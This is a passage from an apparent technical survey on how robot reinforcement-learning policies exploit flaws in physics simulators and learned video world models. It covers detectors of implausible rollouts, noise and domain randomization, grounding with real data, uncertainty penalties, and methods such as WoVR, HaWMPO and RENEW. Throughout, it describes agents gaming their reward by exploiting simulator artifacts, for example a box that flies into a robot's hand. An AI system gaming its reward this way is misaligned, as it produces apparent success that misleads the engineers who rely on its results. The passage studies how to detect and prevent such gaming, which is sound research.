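General-purpose vision-language models may be unreliable for screening generated rollouts. *PhyDetEx* (2025) reports that even strong ones struggle to detect physically implausible events. Some benchmarks also overstate their ability. According to *TRAVL* (2025), the questions in one popular benchmark steer models toward the implausible answers even when no video is shown.

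Specialized detectors do better. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, report scores of 98.3 and 93.3 percent on two benchmarks where several large models are near chance. Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *RoboProbe*, built a detector specifically for generated robot videos. It looks for five faults:

- an object that moves before anything touches it
- an object that appears, disappears or duplicates
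- an object that passes through a solid surface
- a robot part that bends or stretches
- a rigid object that changes shape

The humanoid's "invisible force" and teleporting box are examples of the first two. To detect an object passing through a surface, the system reconstructs both in 3D, selects the frames where they may overlap, and has Gemini 4 Argon judge them.

In a test on 761 generated videos labelled by people and 130 real ones, the detector ranked a faulty video above a sound one 89.4 percent of the time on average, compared with 82.8 percent for Gemini alone. For solid surfaces, choosing the frames by geometry raised Gemini's figure from 78.1 to 89.4 percent.

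False alarms are a problem when faults are rare. The solid-surface test caught 92 percent of the labelled faults but also flagged 10 percent of the real videos. If one rollout in 100 contained such a fault, only about one in 12 flagged rollouts would be faulty. The Gemini calls also cost 4 to 7 cents each, so checking millions of rollouts would be expensive.

*HaWMPO* describes a detector that can run during policy training and scores each eight-frame clip using the images and the robot's commands. On 50 clips labelled by people, it ranked a hallucinated clip above an accurate one 94 percent of the time. A score based only on poor image quality did so 31 percent of the time, worse than guessing, so clear images do not indicate correct physics. The detector learned by comparing generated clips with recordings of the same actions, so it may be unreliable in the unfamiliar situations that an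 exploiting agent seeks out.

For worlds that nobody has inspected, the most practical approach is probably to run a bug-hunting agent, screen its rollouts with a detector, and have people examine the flagged ones. Each fault they confirm can then be removed to test whether the policy of interest relies on it. This approach can catch visible exploits, but it may miss a wrong friction value if the resulting motion looks normal. It would also miss many cues that break no law of physics, such as a coin that is always at the end of the level.

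## What reduces reliance on artifacts?

Engineers can make an artifact a poor predictor of reward, correct the simulator with data from the target setting, restrict the policy to situations where a learned model is accurate, or repair and discount false rollouts during training. The approaches differ most in how much engineers must know about an artifact beforehand. Data from the target setting protects best against unnoticed artifacts, but it is expensive to collect and covers only the situations that the policy reaches in that setting.

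### When noise becomes an artifact

Adding random noise to a simulator is one of the oldest remedies, but the wrong kind of noise can become an artifact itself. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, evolved neural networks in simulation to control the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres across. In one task it had to roam a small arena without hitting anything, and in the other it had to drive toward a desk lamp. For each task, they ran evolution five times with no noise in the simulator, five times with as much noise as they had measured on the real robot, and five times with double that amount. Then they loaded the 30 controllers onto the robot and scored, out of ten, how well each one behaved in simulation and how closely the real behaviour matched it. These are the averages:

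| Noise in the simulator | Obstacles: quality in simulation | Obstacles: match with reality | Lamp: quality in simulation | Lamp: match with reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Double | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

Realistic noise gave the best averages on both tasks. But the researchers did the scoring themselves and had only five runs per setting, so the individual failures are more informative than the averages.

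In the noiseless simulator, one controller learned to turn exactly 90 degrees each time, which let it circle the arena forever. It couldn't detect obstacles on one side, but it didn't need to on that circuit. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it left the circuit and hit things.

A lamp-seeking controller that evolved with double noise failed for the opposite reason. It used one light sensor on each side, and when the robot faced the lamp directly, neither reading was quite high enough to drive it forward. In the simulator, noise occasionally pushed both readings over the threshold and the robot advanced. The real sensors were less noisy, so the real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed away into the wall.

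### Jakobi's rule

Two years later, Jakobi explained that the extra noise had caused problems because it was present in every trial, so a controller could count on it. He concluded that a builder should vary every implementation aspect of a simulator from one trial to the next, not only within a trial. Suppose the false wall behind the robot in his maze gives high sensor readings in one trial, low ones in another and random ones in a third. A controller that steers by the wall will do badly in some of those trials, which lowers its average score across all of them, so evolution will favour a controller that ignores the wall.

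The way a simulated feature varies must itself change from trial to trial. In a simulation of a robot with a camera, Jakobi knew only the range of brightness that a wall could have. In some trials he made the brightness flicker over time, in others he made it change as the robot turned, and in the rest he kept it constant. He also varied the base set slightly, by about as much as his model might be wrong, so that controllers would tolerate the model's errors.

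Jakobi tested the rule on two robots. For the maze, evolution took about four hours on a computer and would have taken more than 17 months of continuous trials on a real Khepera. The resulting controller took the correct turn in all 60 real trials. Twenty of those were in a corridor 11 centimetres wide, narrower than any in the simulation.

The robot with the camera had to tell a white triangle from a white square and drive to the triangle, under lamps that flashed at different rates. It succeeded in 195 of 200 trials. Colleagues had earlier evolved controllers for this task directly on the real robot, under ordinary lighting. Those controllers were about 80 percent reliable in suitable lighting but failed completely under the flashing lamps. For this task, evolving a controller in a crude simulator with the right variation made it more robust than evolving it on the real robot without that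 variation.

These results show that the rule can work, but Jakobi tested only one controller per task and did not evolve others in the same simulators without the variation. The variation also made evolution harder. Repeated runs on the triangle task with his colleagues' networks and algorithm produced no reliable controller, so he had to replace both.

### Domain randomization

Domain randomization applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning. According to Da and colleagues, engineers commonly vary textures, lighting, colours, object positions, and the camera's position and field of view. Others vary the physics. Too much variation can destabilize training, so some methods start with narrow ranges. One of them, Automatic Domain Randomization, widens the ranges as the policy improves, which also means engineers don't have to set them by hand.

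Muratore and colleagues' experiment is still among the clearest evidence that randomization helps transfer. Policies trained in a single simulator nearly always failed on two real machines, while most of those trained in randomized simulators succeeded. Choi and colleagues more recently reported a gain from 21.7 to 75.0 percent on a real robot, but they combined randomization with reinforcement learning in many generated scenes, so the result does not show how much randomization contributed.

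Randomization only has to make an artifact less reliable than the real cue, although the gap may need to be larger for real networks if the artifact is easier to detect.

The variation must change the artifact itself. In hide-and-seek it did not, because the movement rule that allowed box surfing stayed the same. A designer may disrupt an unknown artifact by luck. Jakobi and colleagues examined the idea that extra noise would blur faults nobody had modelled, but called their evidence for it inconclusive.

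Engineers could vary artifacts they have not identified by training the agent in worlds from several generators. Suppose one generator adds the shimmer to the correct door and another does not. The agent must learn to read the sign in the second generator's worlds. It may still follow the shimmer wherever one appears, but in a target setting with no shimmer it can use the sign and score 90 percent. This would not help if both generators add the shimmer, perhaps because they were trained on the same videos.

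### Correcting the simulator with real data

Randomization cannot remove an error that every version of the simulator shares. *Reinforced Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Karnan, Desai and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a difference between variance and bias. Robust training deals with variance among simulators, while "grounding" uses data from the target setting to correct the bias they share.

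The most direct form of grounding is to measure the robot and adjust the simulator's masses, friction and delays. Hanna and Stone (2017), in *Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation*, introduced a method that works even when engineers cannot change those settings. It has five steps:

1. Run the current policy on the robot and in the simulator, and record both.
2. Use the robot's recordings to train a forward model, which predicts the next real state from the current state and action.
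3. Use the simulator's recordings to train an inverse model, which predicts what action would take the simulator from one given state to another.
4. Put the two models in front of the simulator, so that when the policy chooses action *a* in state *s*, the simulator receives a different action:

$$g(s,a)=f_{\text{sim}}^{-1}\big(s,\;f_{\text{real}}(s,a)\big)$$

5. Train the policy in this altered simulator, then return to the first step with the new policy.

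Suppose a real arm is twice as heavy as the simulated one. A push of 10 units moves the real arm about as far as a push of 5 moves the simulated arm, so the simulator receives a push of 5 whenever the policy chooses 10. The policy learns to push harder without anyone correcting the simulated arm's mass or knowing that it was wrong.

Hanna and Stone used the method to teach the NAO, a small humanoid robot, to walk. The robot's walk was 43 percent faster than a leading hand-coded one. Karnan and colleagues report that training in the same simulator without the correction produced a very unstable walk.

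That walking policy had only 16 parameters. When Karnan and colleagues tried the method with neural-network policies, it often failed, probably because the errors of its forward and inverse models add up. They demonstrated the problem by using the method to match a simulator to an identical copy of itself. The method should have left every action unchanged, but it altered many of them, so trying to remove a simulator's errors can add new ones.

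Their own version replaces the pair of models in the fourth step with a single network, trained by reinforcement learning to choose actions that bring the simulator's next state close to the forward model's prediction. In three MuJoCo tasks, policies trained this way did as well as policies trained directly in the target setting. But the target was only a modified simulator. For instance, it made a hopping robot's torso 27 percent heavier. Each round of correction used 50 target trajectories, and the hopper needed about three rounds.

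The original method predicts one next state for each action. In *Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning*, Hanna and colleagues (2021) found that it can perform poorly when the same action has varying results, and developed a version that learns the variation. The *SGAT poster* reports that the NAO robot learned a stable walk on uneven ground with this version, although the simulator had only flat ground. The researchers knew the ground was uneven but did not have to model it in the simulator.

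Recent work on larger humanoids uses a simpler correction. *ASAP* (2025) describes replaying a real robot's recorded actions in the simulator and training a network to add a small change Δ to each one, so that the simulated motion follows the recorded motion. The simulator then becomes

$$s_{t+1}=f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\;a_t+\Delta(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

and the policy trains further in it. *From Experts to a Generalist* (2025) applies the same correction using more than a hundred real recordings. Separate corrections for different kinds of movement fitted better than one general correction.

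Grounding tailors the simulator to one target environment. *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation* (2020) contrasts this with randomization, which is meant to produce a policy that works in many environments. A second robot with a worn motor might therefore need its own recordings.

These methods correct the simulated effects of actions but leave the agent's observations unchanged. For images, Da and colleagues describe domain adaptation, which aligns the features that a network extracts from simulated and real pictures. In one common form, a second network learns to classify pictures as simulated or real from these features, while the first network learns to produce features that make the classification fail. A shimmer that occurs only in the simulator would identify a picture as simulated, so training would push the first network to stop encoding it,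 even if nobody knew the shimmer existed. The network may also discard useful information that is merely more common in one set of pictures.

### Keeping the policy where the model is reliable

Another approach, for learned world models, is to leave the model's errors in place and keep the policy away from them. In 2019, Janner and colleagues introduced MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which starts many short imagined rollouts from states recorded in the target setting instead of imagining whole episodes. Errors build up over a rollout, which limits how long it can safely run. If each predicted step has a 2 percent chance of going wrong, a 10-step rollout stays correct 82 percent of the time and a 100-step rollout only 13 percent.

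A short rollout doesn't protect against a prediction that is wrong from the first step, such as a box that jumps into a robot's hand. To find where such errors occur, engineers often train several networks on the same recordings, each from a different random start. The networks' predictions tend to match where recordings are plentiful and differ where they are scarce.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues summarize how earlier methods use the disagreement. MOReL (2020) stops a rollout when uncertainty passes a threshold. MOPO (2020) lets the rollout continue but subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward. COMBO (2021) doesn't measure uncertainty at all and instead restrains the agent's estimates of how valuable unfamiliar actions are. MOPO's penalized reward has the form

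$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where *u* is the uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a robot can earn a predicted 10 points by making a box fly into its hand, with a total uncertainty of 3, or 7 points by grasping the box properly, with an uncertainty of 0.5. With the penalty, the exploit is worth 10 − 3λ and the grasp 7 − 0.5λ, so the grasp becomes the better choice when λ is above 1.2. If λ is above 14, both are worth less than nothing, and the best policy is to stand still.

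The penalty fails if the networks all predict the flying box with equal confidence. For example, if the uncertainty is 0.5 for both actions, the exploit stays 3 points ahead however large λ is.

Newer systems for video models adapt the same ideas. Some end a simulated rollout early when several sampled futures differ too much, and Dreamer 4 penalizes its policy for departing from human play. WoVR, a system for robot arms, starts some rollouts from recorded moments, as MBPO did, but chooses moments close to where the policy fails.

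### WoVR: shorter rollouts and an updated model

*WoVR* describes three measures against false rollouts. The video model receives the first frame of the rollout along with the latest four, which keeps the scene from drifting. Some rollouts start from a keyframe, a recorded moment shortly before the original policy typically gets into trouble. If they started from the beginning, the model would have to generate everything up to that moment, and its errors might turn a real failure into an imagined success. Partway through training, the developers also run the improved policy in the target environment and retrain the model on the results.

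They compared WoVR with other methods on LIBERO, the robot simulator, which served as the target environment. Every policy started by imitating demonstrations. Each kind of reinforcement learning could then use 2,500 LIBERO attempts for each of four groups of tasks. These are the average success rates:

| Training after imitation | Started from one demonstration per task | Started from all demonstrations |
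|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 88.1% |
| Reinforcement learning directly in LIBERO | 44.6% | 89.7% |
| WMPO, an earlier method that uses a video model | 50.9% | 92.4% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 96.0% |

The developers then removed one measure at a time on two of the groups. On those groups, imitation alone averaged 50.0 percent and the full system averaged 82.5 percent. The average was 79.7 percent without keyframes, and 77.5 percent when all 2,500 attempts came from the original policy, so that the model never learned from the improved policy. Removing either measure lowered the average by only a few points, so much of the gain evidently comes from reinforcement learning in a reasonably accurate model.

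Retraining also brought success in the model closer to success in LIBERO, which made the imagined results more trustworthy. Before retraining, success in the model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind.

The developers also tested WoVR on two kinds of real robot arm, with three tasks each. On a Franka arm, 72 of 90 attempts succeeded, compared with 58 for WMPO and 46 for imitation alone. On the less precise Piper arm, the corresponding numbers of successes were 26, 17 and 14, and the difference between WoVR and WMPO could be due to chance. These tests show that the policies improved on real robots, but not that the improvement came from preventing exploits. Many of the failures that WoVR reduced were unstable grasps and badly timed releases by the imitation-only policy, which had never trained in a world model.

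### HaWMPO: less reward for doubtful success

*HaWMPO* builds on WoVR's video model and adds the detector that scores how likely each eight-frame clip is to be false. If *H* is that score, between 0 and 1, and *R* is the original reward, the policy receives

$$\hat R=(1-\alpha H)\,R$$

where α is usually 0.3. An apparent success with a score of 0.8 then earns 0.76 instead of 1, and one with a score of 0.1 earns 0.97.

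The discount has less effect than it appears to, because the training method scores each attempt relative to its group, subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If two attempts in a group of eight succeed through an exploit and the other six fail, each exploit gets an adjusted score of 1.62 whether its reward is 1 or 0.76, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the discount. If one of the two successes is real, the discount does matter, and the real success scores 1.86 while the exploit scores 1.34. But the exploit's score is still positive, so training makes it more likely. The method therefore works best once the policy already produces some real successes to compare with the false ones.

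On three groups of LIBERO tasks, the average success rate was 48.7 percent for imitation, 56.8 percent for WMPO, 60.9 percent for WoVR without the retraining step, and 63.7 percent with the detector. Nearly all of the detector's gain over WoVR came from one group, where success rose from 69.2 to 77.2 percent. In another group, success fell from 64.0 to 61.6 percent. Raising α to 1 increased the 61.6 percent to 66.2 percent, but the developers found this setting by testing in LIBERO, and doing the same for a robot would require more real trials.

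On a real G1 humanoid, 32 of 40 attempts at two tasks succeeded, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for imitation. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The detector may also have learned partly from the wrong signal, because a quarter of its training target was image quality, which on its own identified false clips worse than guessing would.

### RENEW: asking which rollout looks real

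*HaWMPO* leaves the model's false predictions in place. Bhamidipaty and colleagues' method, RENEW, corrects them using judgments of which of two imagined events is more realistic. Asking which attempt went better could instead reinforce exploits. For example, an agent that passes through a wall may reach its goal in three steps instead of seven, and a judge may prefer that attempt because it is faster.

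The method looks for situations in which three copies of the model disagree and generates pairs of possible outcomes there. If the model gives the two outcomes probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, it treats the chance that a judge will prefer the first as

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2}$$

Training then adjusts the model so that this chance fits the actual judgments. If the model gives a probability of 0.3 to the agent stopping at a wall and 0.6 to it passing through, the predicted chance that a judge prefers stopping is one in three. When the judge does prefer stopping, training raises that outcome's probability relative to the other.

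The baseline used the same procedure but chose situations at random. In the ten-by-ten mazes, RENEW brought the share of correct predictions to 97.2 percent, compared with 93.2 percent for random choice with the same number of judgments. In twenty-by-twenty mazes, RENEW's advantage was small, at 94.9 against 93.2 percent. In the puzzle game Sokoban, judgments about random situations made the model worse than before, while RENEW reduced its error by about a third.

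Judgments contain much less information than recordings. In mazes and other small games, a model trained only on judgments needed about a million of them to roughly match or exceed the accuracy of a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. In all these tests, Bhamidipaty and colleagues used a program with access to the true outcome as the judge. They did not test the method with human judges or on a robot, whereas WoVR and HaWMPO were both tested on robots.

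### What the remedies cost

A policy that must work in every randomized simulator can become too cautious. A walking robot trained on surfaces from ice to rubber may take short, careful steps everywhere if it cannot sense which surface it is on. Karnan and colleagues compared grounding with adding noise to the agent's actions. Even with the best of several noise settings, policies trained with noise transferred well only on the simplest of the three tasks.

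*Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty et al., 2026) reports that teams have largely given up heavy randomization for this reason and now measure their robots carefully instead. But the measured settings for one simulator may not suit another, so switching is often impractical once a team has tuned one. This presumably also makes it harder to check a policy for artifacts by running it in a second simulator.

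They also argue that realism can stop a policy from learning. Reinforcement learning starts with random movements. A heavy robot needs stiff joint control to hold itself up, and under stiff control random movements soon require more torque than the motors can supply. If a robot doubles in every dimension, the stiffness it needs grows about 16-fold, but its motors' maximum torque grows only about 8-fold.

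Their solution, used on the humanoid robot Apollo, separates learning a movement from making it realistic. They first trained a policy in an easy simulator with no joint friction, delays or torque limits, along with a network that predicts the robot's next pose. They then trained a new policy in a carefully tuned simulator, with a reward for following the predicted poses. Only this second policy runs on the robot, so a movement that exploits unlimited motor torque would reach the robot only if it persisted through training with realistic motors. The paper gives no success rates and no comparison with training in the tuned simulator alone.

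Monaci and colleagues' navigation agents provide some evidence that removing an artifact from the start can be worse than removing it later. The small network did better without wall sliding if it had first learned with it.

Collecting real data takes robot time and can damage the robot. Correcting an exploit usually requires the robot to attempt it, which could be dangerous if the exploit involves hitting a wall or applying too much force. WoVR's retraining step used 1,000 new attempts per group of LIBERO tasks. These take little effort in a simulator, but on a real arm someone would have to reset the objects after most of them.

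### Artifacts that nobody has noticed

Three artifacts show how the remedies differ when nobody suspects a problem: the fish's fast flutter, the shimmer at the correct door, and the box that flies into the humanoid's hand.

| Remedy | Flutter in a physics engine | Shimmer in the images | Flying box in a learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization | Works only if it changes how thrust depends on the tail beat | Works only if it moves or hides the shimmer | Works only if it disrupts the false prediction |
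| Target data | Works if the real fish tries the flutter | Works if engineers compare or align real and simulated images | Works if the robot tries the movement and the model learns from the failure |
| Uncertainty penalty | Does not apply to a single engine | Fails if the networks agree on the shimmer | Works if the networks disagree about the box |
| Judging rollouts | Works only if the judge knows how water should respond | Probably fails, because nothing impossible happens | Usually works, because the error is obvious |

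Data from the target environment works best because nobody has to guess what is wrong with the simulator. Grounding is particularly suited to exploits, since running the policy in the target environment exposes the fault it relies on. If the fish flutters in a real pool and hardly moves, the forward model learns that fluttering produces little thrust, and the corrected simulator stops rewarding it. The engineers could fix the problem without learning that the simulated water lacked a wake.

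Uncertainty penalties and automatic detectors can also act on faults that nobody has identified, and they can screen far more rollouts than could be repeated on a real robot. But both can miss an error that looks plausible and that the model predicts with high confidence.

Cues are harder to remove than exploits, even with target data. For example, levels that still had the coin at the right-hand end would give engineers nothing to correct in the CoinRun agent. Engineers need data from situations in which the cue doesn't predict the reward. They can collect it deliberately only if they suspect the cue. Otherwise, they have to rely on the target setting being varied enough to include such situations by chance.
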